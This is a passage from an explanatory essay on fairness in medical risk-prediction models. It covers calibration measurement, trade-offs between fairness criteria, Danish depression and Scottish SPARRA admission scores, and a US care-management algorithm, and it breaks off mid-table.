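The last reason doesn't fit the start-up scenario. A municipality with money for 1,000 places would presumably offer them to the 1,000 people with the highest scores, which is a decision rule. The first reason fits much better, because the threshold would change with every budget. But a changing threshold is also a reason to check classifications over a range of thresholds, and it doesn't by itself show that checking the probabilities is enough.

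### Why small groups look badly calibrated

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. To compute it, researchers sort people into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of people who had the outcome. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight.

Chance inflates this number, especially in small groups. Suppose ten people each have a score of 30% and a true risk of 30%. On average, three will have the outcome, but often two or four will, and the gap between the score and the observed rate counts as positive either way. The average gap is 11 percentage points. For 1,000 such people it is only 1.2 points, although the scores are equally good. Comparing a small minority with a large majority can therefore make the model look worse calibrated for the minority even when it is not.

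Squaring the gaps makes the effect of chance easier to remove. If a bin has n people, an average score of s, a true risk of p and an observed share of o, the expected squared gap is

E[(o − s)²] = (p − s)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is the real calibration error and the second is noise, which shrinks as the bin grows. We don't know p, but o(1 − o)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise, so we can subtract it. If five of the ten people have the outcome, the squared gap is 0.040 and the correction is 0.028, which leaves 0.012. If exactly three do, the corrected value is slightly negative. When the scores are perfectly calibrated, the corrected values average zero over many repetitions, as they should.

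Petersen and colleagues combine this correction with a way of choosing the number of bins:

1. Sort the group's members by score and divide them into bins of at least ten people.
2. Find the largest number of bins at which the observed share still rises from each bin to the next. With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. With too many, noise makes the shares jump up and down.
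3. In each bin, square the gap and subtract the correction.
4. Average the results over the bins and take the square root.

They tested this in two simulations. In one, the scores were exactly right, and in the other, the true risk was the square of the score, so a score of 50% meant a risk of 25%. The usual measures, with 15 bins, came out much too high in small samples, especially when the scores were exactly right. The combined measure did better than all the alternatives. The reason for the correction holds generally, although two simulations are a fairly narrow test.

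Even after correction, the average calibration error does not show whether a score overestimates or underestimates risk. Matos and colleagues advise caution when comparing calibration errors for this reason and because the results depend on the binning. They also want a calibration plot for each group, and Petersen and colleagues provide plots.

### What the model did in different groups

Petersen and colleagues formed groups from combinations of up to three characteristics, such as age, gender and income, and kept the 886 groups with at least 2,000 people in the test data. For each group, they resampled the test data 200 times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. They prefer to report an interval for each group rather than a significance test of the difference, so that experts in the field can judge which gaps matter.

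Overall calibration was very good, with a corrected error below 0.01 (one percentage point), and the overall AUROC was above 0.7. Calibration clearly varied between groups and tended to be worse in small ones. Group AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75.

Chance is unlikely to explain that range. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.60 in a group of 2,000 people, half of them with depression, has a 95% interval of about 0.575 to 0.625. Comparing the highest and lowest of 886 estimates exaggerates the range, but not by enough to produce a gap of 0.15. In the same paper's other case study, on reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia, the smaller sample made the intervals so wide that Petersen and colleagues could say almost nothing about fairness, even after dropping groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data.

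The reason the AUROCs differ is less clear. Petersen and colleagues list several possible causes of such gaps, including too few people from a group in the training data, missing information that matters more for some groups, and noisier records. People in some groups may also be more alike. The model predicts from age and income, among other things, so it has less to rank people by within a group of similar age and income. A low AUROC in such a group would not mean that its members received worse estimates than they would have as part of a larger group.

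The check also relies on the recorded diagnoses being correct, so it would miss it if depression were underdiagnosed in some group. Petersen and colleagues warn that their measures can miss unfairness of any size when the records are biased.

Acting on the scores would create a different problem for the municipality. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that effective treatment makes an accurate score look too high. If 100 people each have a true risk of 40% and a prevention programme halves it, only 20 become depressed, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk by 20 percentage points. If one group gets into the programme more easily than another, the two groups' calibration will differ even if the scores were equally accurate for both. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare the scores with an estimate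 of what would have happened without treatment, which requires good data on who received treatment and why.

### Calibration and equal error rates

The best-known obstacle to satisfying several fairness measures at once is a theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Critics showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants, and its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

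The theorem concerns three conditions: calibration within groups; balance for the positive class, which means that people with the outcome have the same average score in each group; and balance for the negative class, which means the same for people without the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

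The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members with the outcome, and x the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the group's mean score equal its base rate, so by + (1 − b)x = b. If y is less than 1, this rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b).

If two groups have the same x and the same y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is y = 1, which forces x to be 0 and makes prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

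Many people conclude from this that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates in groups with different base rates. Petersen and colleagues call that a misconception. They say that the conflict arises only if both criteria apply to the same object, either the score or the classification. We can test this with two groups of 80 people:

| Group | Score | People | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
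|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| E | 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| F | 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| F | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are 50% in E and 25% in F. A 40% threshold flags the higher-scoring people in each group. The true-positive rate is then 75% in both groups (30 of 40 in E and 15 of 20 in F), and the false-positive rate is 25% in both (10 of 40 and 15 of 60). Petersen and colleagues are right that calibrated scores can give equal error rates. The AUROC is also 0.75 in both groups, so the score passes their test of equal epistemic value. It fails both balance conditions, as the theorem implies. For example, people with the outcome have an average score of 62.5% in group E and 40% in group F.

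*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) is consistent with the example above, although it shows that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false-negative rates. The paper defines error rates by the average scores of people with and without the outcome, so its constraints are versions of balance.

The reply has limits, however, because the equal error rates in groups E and F depend on the threshold. At 20%, the model flags everyone in group E but only 30 people in group F. If we required equal true-positive and false-positive rates at every threshold, the theorem would apply again. The mean score of any set of people is their flag rate averaged over all thresholds. Among people with the outcome, the flag rate is the true-positive rate, so equal true-positive rates at every threshold would give them the same mean score in both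 groups. Equal false-positive rates would do the same for people without the outcome.

The conflict also returns if the user sees only the flag. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a classification is a score with just two bins. In group E, 75% of flagged people have the outcome, compared with 50% in group F. A doctor can tell this from the scores, but not from the label "high risk" unless someone supplies the figures for each group. The reply therefore works better for a score that informs than for a tool that issues a recommendation.

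Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker criterion. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one, called Spanning, that keeps some of calibration's properties and is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Giving up full calibration is a considerable loss for a score that patients will read as a probability.

### Does fairness require calibration?

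Even if a score can meet several statistical criteria at once, fairness may not require all of them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one that could plausibly be required. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, because nobody could predict better and it ignores the rooms.

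Now suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads. The false-positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false-negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The base rates are equal, so unequal base rates are not the whole explanation for unequal error rates. Hedden examines eleven proposed fairness criteria, and the algorithm violates all but calibration within groups. He argues that since the algorithm is fair, the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness.

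Hedden defends calibration by arguing that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. He doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he allows that violating the other criteria can be a sign of unfairness.

The example is also a problem for Petersen and colleagues, who cite Hedden in support of calibration. The coin algorithm fails their second test because its AUROC is 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B. The AUROC is lower in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50, and no better algorithm exists. A gap in AUROC can therefore be a good reason to look for missing information about a group, but it does not prove unfairness. In the Danish results, the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 could come from poor information, from groups whose members are alike, or both.

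"People Are Not Coins" makes the main published objection to Hedden's case. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that Hedden's case doesn't extend to most systems in use today and that the criteria might still be necessary for some common ones. The coin analogy is strained for the depression model. A coin's label gives everything there is to know about its chances, whereas the model's score is an average for people with similar age, income and so on, and better information might distinguish between them. Income and immigrant background can also affect both a person's health and the records about it, while room membership has no effect on the coins.

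*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions calibration as a fairness criterion, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. This objection is weaker in medicine. Few employers tell applicants their probability of doing well in the job, but a doctor may well tell a patient that their risk is 20%. If that figure is right only for other groups, the patient has received worse information than patients in those groups.

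Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, divides an automated decision into a predictive model, which turns facts about a person into a probability, and a decision function, which turns the probability into an action according to how good or bad the possible results are. Only predictions can be assessed for accuracy, and only decisions for expected benefit. Beigang argues that moral standards divide in the same way. Predictive fairness means that the predictions have no systematic errors for a particular group, and allocative fairness means that the decisions distribute goods in line with principles of justice. He thinks that attempts to find a single fairness criterion keep meeting counterexamples and contradictions because they treat two kinds of wrong as one.

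*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* accepts the distinction between predictions and decisions but denies that a prediction can be fair by itself, because fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives. Hedden anticipates this objection, and one of his replies is that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, for example when someone disbelieves a witness because of the witness's race. Patients also use risk estimates in their own thinking and planning, so an inaccurate estimate can harm them before any doctor acts on it. But the objection does show that establishing predictive fairness does not establish whether the allocation is fair, which matters a great deal for the municipality in the Danish scenario.

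### When places are scarce

Petersen and colleagues show that ranking people by a fair score can distribute places unfairly. They propose that a group's share of the places should match its share of the people with the outcome, however many places there are. Suppose the municipality puts groups E and F on one list. Group F has 20 of the 60 people who will have depression, so by this standard it should get a third of the places.

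| Places, in order of score | To group E | To group F | Group F's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| 110 | 80 | 30 | 27% |

Group F gets no places when there are 40 and more than its share when there are 70. The scores are calibrated in both groups and have equal AUROCs, so neither of Petersen and colleagues' own tests detects this. Meeting the standard at every cut-off requires changing some of the scores, which would then no longer be the best estimates of risk.

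Petersen and colleagues summarise the problem with one number for each group. At each threshold, they divide the group's share of the places by its share of the people with the outcome, and count any ratio above 1 as 1. They then average the ratios over the thresholds, weighting each threshold by the number of people with that score. A value of 1 means that the group never gets less than its share. The value is 0.90 for group E and 0.70 for group F.

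In the Danish data, people in groups with higher AUROCs tended to receive more extreme scores, so the model selected them earlier. Groups whose depression was harder to predict had scores closer to the middle and tended to miss out when there were few places. Differences in the epistemic value of scores can therefore lead to unequal access to care, even if nobody is to blame for those differences.

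Whether this is unfair depends on what the places are for. If the municipality gave group F a third of the 40 places, the programme would reach about 27 people who will have depression, rather than 30. It would also pass over people in group E with a 75% risk in favour of people in group F with a 50% risk. That could be defensible if group F already had worse access to care, or had more severe depression, which a yes-or-no diagnosis does not record. Petersen and colleagues suggest showing users both the estimated risk and a separate suggested ranking, though they acknowledge that this raises further questions about how people would use the two together.

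### Comparing ranks across groups

An ordinary AUROC for group F compares its members only with one another, but a shared list also ranks them against group E. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) proposed xAUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome in one group scores higher than a random person without it in the other. Here, a person with the outcome in group E outranks a person without it in group F 94% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the groups are swapped. Kallus and Zhou call this difference of 38 percentage points the xAUC disparity. They applied the measure to predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, and found disparities that comparisons within groups had not revealed.

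People in group F have lower scores because fewer of them will have the outcome. This creates a real disparity between E and F, but it doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the scores. Like the balance conditions, xAUC can make an accurate model look unfair when base rates differ.

It also produces many numbers, with nine comparisons for only three groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, reduce this to one number per group. Their group-level AUROC pairs people who had the outcome with people who did not, and uses every pair that includes at least one member of the group. They define a group-level concordance index in the same way. The concordance index adapts AUROC to outcomes that happen over time, and gives the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier had the higher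 score.

The simplification loses important information about direction. For groups E and F, the group-level AUROCs are 0.81 and 0.82, which suggests no problem, but xAUC is 94% in one direction and 56% in the other. With only two groups, both group-level AUROCs include every cross-group pair, so any difference between them must come from within-group pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores direction and regard this as part of what makes it easy to interpret.

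Using US health records, they applied it to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for estimating cardiovascular risk. The test data covered 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 (1.8%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over an average of about seven years.

| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group-level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
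| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Within groups, PREVENT ranked Black, White and Asian patients about equally well. The group-level figures differ more, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of disparities that the usual comparison hides. But the two group-level measures give conflicting results. Among the three racial groups, PREVENT works best for Asian patients by concordance and worst by AUROC. The same reversal occurs for Hispanic patients, and the figure for people with public insurance is below the within-group value on one measure and far above it on the other.

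The reversal is puzzling because the two measures should use mostly the same pairs. Fewer than 2% of patients had an event, so nearly every pair consists of one person who had an event and one who didn't. The main difference is that the concordance index leaves out pairs in which the event-free person's follow-up ended before the other person's event. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical", but they don't explain the reversal or give confidence intervals. Until someone explains it, these figures are poor evidence about which patients PREVENT ranks badly.

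Matos and colleagues advise against using xAUC and similar measures for now, because the measures lack a clear motivation, enough detail to implement them and thorough clinical validation. Their review predates Wang and colleagues' article, but much of the criticism also applies to the newer measure, since Wang and colleagues leave most of its statistical properties for later work.

Checking calibration within each group already covers much of what these measures are meant to detect. If a model halved every score in group F, the group's AUROC would not change, but its members would rank lower in the shared list. Both xAUC and a calibration plot would show the change, and the plot would also show that the scores were half what they should be. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, a person with a 50% score has a higher chance of the outcome than a person with a 25% score, whatever their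 groups. Any remaining cross-group disparity comes from how risk is distributed in each group and how much information the model has about it, and xAUC alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

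## Emergency-admission scores for Scottish family doctors: a score in use with no single threshold

Unlike the Danish depression tool, whose use was hypothetical, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) is in use. It estimates the probability, from 1% to 99%, that a person will have an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Public Health Scotland, the national public health agency, calculates it every month for about 80% of the population. Family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs) use it to plan anticipatory care, which aims to prevent crises.

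The first version of the score dates from 2006. Version 3, in use since 2012, consists of four logistic regression models for different kinds of patient, such as people aged 75 or over and younger adults who have recently visited an emergency department. A 30-year-old who qualifies for two of the models gets the higher score. The predictors include age, sex, long-term conditions, prescriptions, past hospital visits and how deprived the person's area is, but not ethnicity or rural residence.

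A fourth version uses more complex machine learning. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, a detailed fairness study of SPARRA, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) expected this version to enter national use that year. *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page by the Vallejos Group, which helped develop the new version, describes its introduction as still to come. GPs will receive the new predictions automatically, according to HDR UK, a health data institute.

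### Who sets the cut-off

The Scottish Government's early guidance for practices, *SPARRA Made Easy*, describes lists of patients sent to GP teams four times a year. It lets local health boards set the threshold for "high" risk and says that most teams used 50%. The team discussed each patient on the list and chose between intensive management of the patient's care, lighter support such as advice from a practice nurse, and no change. A district nurse in Lanarkshire describes a list with 14 patients aged 65 or over whose risk was above 50%. Four had died, and others were in long-term care or already had suitable support, so the nurse's team had only three to assess.

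Access has since moved online. Public Health Scotland's *Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) user guide* (2024) covers a platform where users run and view reports themselves.

At one time GPs also had an incentive to review patients with scores from 40% to 60%, to find people not already known to be at high risk. NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* counted 54,190 people aged 65 or over in the same band who were on many kinds of medicine in May 2017. Unlike a decision threshold, the band leaves out a patient with a score of 80% as well as one with a score of 10%, presumably because the practice already knows the higher-risk patient well.

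So SPARRA serves partly to inform doctors and partly as decision support. Doctors see the probability and use their judgement, but somebody usually sets a threshold to decide which patients they will discuss, and that threshold has varied.

### How the score performs in different groups

Thoma and colleagues compared version 3's scores on 1 May 2016 with what happened to 4.29 million people over the following year. They counted deaths as well as emergency admissions, although version 3's training data excluded people who died. The score had already been in use for four years, so if a GP prevented a high-scoring patient's admission, that patient counts as a false alarm in the study.

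They checked calibration and AUROC, the two parts of Petersen and colleagues' test of equal epistemic value, and then calculated flag rates and error rates at cut-offs from 1% to 99%. They found that the score was generally well calibrated in each group. It may overestimate risk in people under 25, but the estimate for that group is very uncertain.

The table gives the AUROCs from the study's preprint and one of the error rates (the share of people below the cut-off who had an emergency admission or died). The largest gaps are rough readings of the published curves.

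| Groups compared | People, in thousands | AUROC | Group with more events below the cut-off | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 / under 25 | 884 / 1,100 | 0.76 / 0.71 | Over 65 | about 12 |
| Men / women | 1,946 / 2,340 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Men | under 0.5 |
| Most / least deprived fifth | 923 / 803 | 0.77 / 0.77 | Most deprived | about 4 |
| White / non-white | 2,862 / 933 | 0.71 / 0.70 | White | about 5 |
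| Urban / rural | 3,571 / 713 | 0.78 / 0.76 | Urban | about 1 |
| Mainland / island | 4,204 / 80 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Mainland | under 1 |

According to the preprint's text, discrimination was slightly better in rural than in urban residents, but this contradicts the preprint's reported figures. The preprint also gives the same standard error for the mainland and island AUROCs, though the island group is about 50 times smaller, so its estimate must be less precise. Neither slip matters much, because the differences are small.

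The ethnicity results are much harder to trust. About 11% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and their average age was 62, compared with 43 for everyone studied. In the records, 22% of people are non-white, but in Scotland's 2011 census about 4% were. Thoma and colleagues nevertheless write that white people are over-represented in their data.

The AUROC was 0.77 overall but only about 0.70 in each of the two ethnic groups, and Thoma and colleagues report in the preprint that the score seemed to underestimate risk in both. One possible explanation is that hospital records were a source of ethnicity data, so people admitted during the study year were more likely to have a recorded ethnicity. Both groups would then contain too many people who had been admitted, whatever their scores. Thoma and colleagues say the missing data make these results difficult to interpret.

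Flag rates differed most by age. They hardly differed between men and women, or between mainland and island residents. White people had higher scores than non-white people, and at some cut-offs their flag rate was about 20 percentage points higher. To find out why, Thoma and colleagues replaced each person in one group with a randomly chosen person from the other group who had the same hospital and prescription history. The gap fell to about two points, so it came almost entirely from differences in those histories. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths only halved, from about 30 points to 15. Deprivation is itself a predictor in the model, which probably explains why much of this gap remained.

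### Reading error rates at every cut-off

Thoma and colleagues speak of false-negative and false-positive rates, but they calculate something different from the true-positive and false-positive rates used so far. With S for the score, Y = 1 for an admission or death, and c for the cut-off, their two quantities for a group g are

false omission rate: P(Y = 1 | S < c, g)

false discovery rate: P(Y = 0 | S ≥ c, g).

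The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who don't. Thoma and colleagues prefer the false omission rate to the usual false-negative rate because it describes the patients a GP would regard as low-risk. They consider missed patients somewhat more worrying than false alarms because a missed patient may miss out on care.

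They plot each rate against the cut-off, with one curve for each group and the difference between the curves underneath. At the right-hand end of the false omission curve, the cut-off is so high that nobody is flagged, so the unflagged people are the whole group and the rate equals the group's base rate. At the left-hand end of the false discovery curve, everyone is flagged and the rate equals one minus the base rate. The gaps at these two ends therefore show only that one group has a higher admission rate than the other. A GP who wants to know what happens at a cut-off of 50% has to read the curves at that point.

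Groups A and B from the earlier example show why it helps to have the whole curve. Half of group A have a score of 5% and half have 25%, while 90% of group B have a score of 10% and the rest have 60%.

| Cut-off | False omission rate, A | False omission rate, B | False discovery rate, A | False discovery rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | nobody unflagged | 75% | 85% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 75% | 40% |
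| 40% | 15% | 10% | nobody flagged | 40% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | nobody flagged | nobody flagged |

At a 20% cut-off, unflagged patients in group B are twice as likely to have the outcome as those in group A, but at 40% those in group A are more likely to have it. Comparing average scores would show no difference, and checking only one of these cut-offs would suggest that one group is consistently worse off. In the SPARRA data, by contrast, Thoma and colleagues report that the gaps in false omission rates persisted across all cut-offs, so the main conclusion in these comparisons does not depend on which cut-off is chosen.

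The choice of which error rate to plot can still change which group looks worse served. Imagine 1,000 older people, of whom 900 have a score of 10% and 100 have 60%, and 1,000 younger people, of whom 980 have a score of 5% and 20 have 60%. If the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 50%, the false omission rate is 10% for the older group and 5% for the younger one, which makes the older group look worse served. But the practice would flag 60 of the 150 older people who are later admitted (40%) and only 12 of the 61 younger ones (20%), so the younger group is worse served by the standard of equal opportunity. The higher false omission rate among Scots over 65 is therefore weak evidence that SPARRA serves them worse.

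For a calibrated score, the false omission rate is the average score of the unflagged people, and the false discovery rate is one minus the average score of the flagged people. A group whose scores tend to be lower will usually have fewer missed admissions among unflagged people and more false alarms among flagged ones. In the Scottish data, the under-25s, the least deprived, rural residents and islanders all fit this pattern, with lower false omission rates and higher false discovery rates than their comparison groups. Because both rates follow from the scores, the gaps matter less to a GP who reads the scores than to one who sees only the label "not high risk".

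### Explaining the gaps

Thoma and colleagues also recalculated the error rates after adjusting for age, sex and deprivation. For each combination of the three, they calculated the false omission rate in each group, then averaged the results using the same weights for both groups. This narrowed the gap between urban and rural residents, so part of the gap came from differences in age, sex and deprivation between the two populations. For example, 25% of urban residents live in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 4% of rural residents.

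The gap between the mainland and the islands grew instead. Islanders are about four years older on average, and older people have higher false omission rates, so the age difference had made the gap look smaller. The adjustment does not explain why unflagged islanders have fewer emergency admissions than similar people on the mainland. They may be healthier, or they may find it harder to reach a hospital.

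In another analysis, accidents, assaults, self-harm and other external causes were over-represented among people with scores below 10% who were admitted to hospital or died, compared with all admissions. This was particularly so for men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas. Respiratory admissions were under-represented in most groups. A low SPARRA score is therefore more reassuring about respiratory admissions than about accidents. This pattern also suggests that some of the missed admissions could not have been predicted from health records by any model, so retraining SPARRA would do little for those patients.

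Thoma and colleagues conclude that the gaps do not indicate a fault in the score and that its makers should not try to remove them. Equalising error rates would make the predictions worse, and they see no obvious benefit to the population's well-being. Their preprint includes a short proof that a practice with a fixed number of places should use the same cut-off for every group. If the practice has chosen everyone above a cut-off, replacing any of them with someone below it swaps a higher risk for a lower one, which lowers the expected number of future admissions among the chosen patients.

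The proof is correct, but it applies only if the practice wants to select as many future admissions as possible. The 40–60 band shows that this was not always the aim. Patients scoring above 60 were more likely to be admitted, but GPs already knew many of them, and a review can only help if it leads to something new. A practice might also prefer to select patients whose admissions it can prevent, even if others are more likely to be admitted.

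### Dividing responsibility between modeller and doctor

A calibrated SPARRA score gives a GP the same quality of evidence about patients in different groups, but it does not determine who gets a review. In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz make the prediction-modeller responsible for supplying a meaningful, robust prediction and all the information the decision-maker needs to address fairness. The decision-maker is responsible for the decisions and their consequences, including the choice of which groups to compare, which fairness measure to use, and how much benefit to give up for fairness.

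Their main example is a bank. Suppose it gains α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. For a repayment probability p, lending is the better choice when pα − (1 − p)β > γ, which rearranges to

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With α = 10, β = 40 and γ = 2, the bank should lend to people whose repayment probability is above 84%. If a higher interest rate raises α to 20, the threshold falls to 70%, even if nothing about the borrowers or the model has changed. Because gaps between groups depend on the threshold, Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that a modeller who does not know the decision rule cannot guarantee fair decisions. Building a fairness constraint into the model works only if the decision-maker follows a rule agreed in advance, which they think is unrealistic in many cases.

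In Scotland, Public Health Scotland and its academic partners build the model, and health boards and practices decide how to use it. The modellers can supply information such as the curves, which Thoma and colleagues put on an online dashboard. There, a practice that reviews everyone above 50% can look up the error rates at that threshold, or at 40% if it prefers to review everyone above 40%.

The division is less convincing for choosing the fairness measure. A nurse with 14 high-scoring patients cannot estimate an error rate for each group, and few practices have anyone who could decide between a false omission rate and a true-positive rate. The modellers have the data and the statistical expertise, while the practices know their patients and how much time their staff have. Health boards are probably better placed than either to choose, since they already set thresholds and are responsible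 for many practices.

### How people's beliefs change the effect of a prediction

In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) use a mathematical model and an experiment to study what happens when the person who receives a prediction has biased beliefs. They define disparity as the difference between the decisions for two groups when all other characteristics are the same, which makes it a version of conditional statistical parity.

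If a computer acts on predictions automatically, leaving group membership out of the model removes this disparity completely. With a human decision-maker, that no longer follows. Suppose the true difference between two groups is Δ and the decision-maker believes it is δ. A prediction based on both groups combined can correct their belief about the overall average, but in the simplest version of the model it contains no information about the difference. The disparity in their decisions stays at δ. If the prediction is specific to each group, the disparity becomes

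wΔ + (1 − w)δ, where w = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/n).

Here τ² measures how uncertain the decision-maker is about each group's average, σ² is the variance between individuals, and n is the number of people in the data, half from each group. The weight w approaches 1 as n grows. If the true difference is 2 points and the decision-maker believes it is 10, the combined prediction leaves a disparity of 10. A group-specific prediction reduces the disparity to 6 when w is one half and to almost 2 when n is very large. Removing group membership from the prediction can therefore increase the disparity in human decisions, although it would eliminate the disparity in automatic ones.

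In the experiment, participants estimated how well other people had done on a maths test and were paid for accuracy. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers, which served as the algorithm. Gillis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions, which differed in whose scores went into the average. The main comparison was between a single average for men and women and a separate average for each gender.

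Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw the combined average estimated, on average, that men had. Among those who saw separate averages, the gap between estimates for men and women was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was an improvement, but it still underrated women relative to men.

The preliminary analysis suggests that participants misjudged how age and education related to maths performance for each gender, rather than simply marking women down compared with men of the same age and education. This fits the model's general prediction, although one might have expected the mechanism to be outright bias. Unlike a GP who has known a patient for years, the participants had little expertise to draw on, and a simple average is much easier to interpret than a SPARRA score. The experiment is good evidence that the design of a prediction can change disparities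 in human decisions, but weak evidence about the size or direction of the effect in a GP practice.

GPs may misjudge risk when they adjust SPARRA scores for characteristics that the score leaves out. A GP who wrongly believes that rural patients are much less likely to need emergency care might mentally lower their scores, and the score alone would not correct the mistake. A calibration plot for rural patients might correct it by showing that a score of 40% already means about a 40% risk for them.

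### Should anyone check classifications when the cut-off is unknown?

Petersen and colleagues argued for judging a score on its probabilities partly because no threshold was known. Thoma and colleagues accept that SPARRA has no fixed threshold but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect people to apply thresholds of some kind to the score, and argue that a fairness check should therefore go beyond calibration. The history of SPARRA supports them. Nobody can discuss every patient in a practice, so even a team that values its own judgement needs some way to produce a shortlist.

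Public Health Scotland cannot know which threshold each team will use. This is a strong objection to publishing a true-positive rate at a single threshold, such as 50%, but a weak one to publishing the rates across all thresholds. The modellers only need to know roughly which thresholds are plausible, as with De Vos and colleagues' measure of parity over a range of thresholds. The share of a group in the 40–60 band can be calculated by subtracting the flag rate above 60% from the flag rate at 40%.

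The curves compare groups at the same cut-off, but different groups may face different cut-offs. For example, two practices might each have time to review 20 patients. One is in a deprived area and has 60 patients with scores above 40%, of whom 20 are above 60%. The other is in an affluent area and has only 20 patients above 40%. If each practice reviews its 20 highest-scoring patients, the cut-off is 60% in the deprived area and 40% in the affluent one. A patient with a score of 50% would get a review only in the affluent area, even though the score is equally accurate in both areas.

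Detecting this would require records of which patients each practice reviewed, because neither a national plot of error rates nor a calibration check would reveal it. Thoma and colleagues did not analyse practices' decisions about whom to review, and say they therefore cannot identify inequity in the care people received.

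## Selection for a care-management programme: one score, two cut-offs and a misleading outcome

SPARRA predicts emergency admissions, which are close to what GPs use it to prevent. A widely used American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care instead predicted their medical costs, and hospitals treated the score as a measure of how much help each patient needed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

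US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on algorithms to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the tool in the study as Impact Pro and gives an estimate of 100 million people affected.

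Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using one record per patient for each year of data. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records.

### One ranking, two uses

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The score is therefore an amount of money rather than a probability. The hospital ranked patients by it and applied two cut-offs:

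- Above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme.
- Above the 55th percentile, it referred patients to their primary care doctor, who received information from their health records and insurance claims and considered whether they would benefit.

The higher cut-off is a clear case of decision support, although it did not guarantee a place in the programme. About 3% of patients were above it, but only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Enrolment also depended on doctors' responses and on administrative rules, such as the requirement to live outside a nursing home.

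The lower cut-off is closer to using the score to inform a decision, because a doctor made the judgement. But the score still had to reach a threshold first, so a score at the 50th percentile did not prompt a referral.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

For predicting cost, the score was about equally good for both groups. For illness, it was not:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
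|---|---|---|
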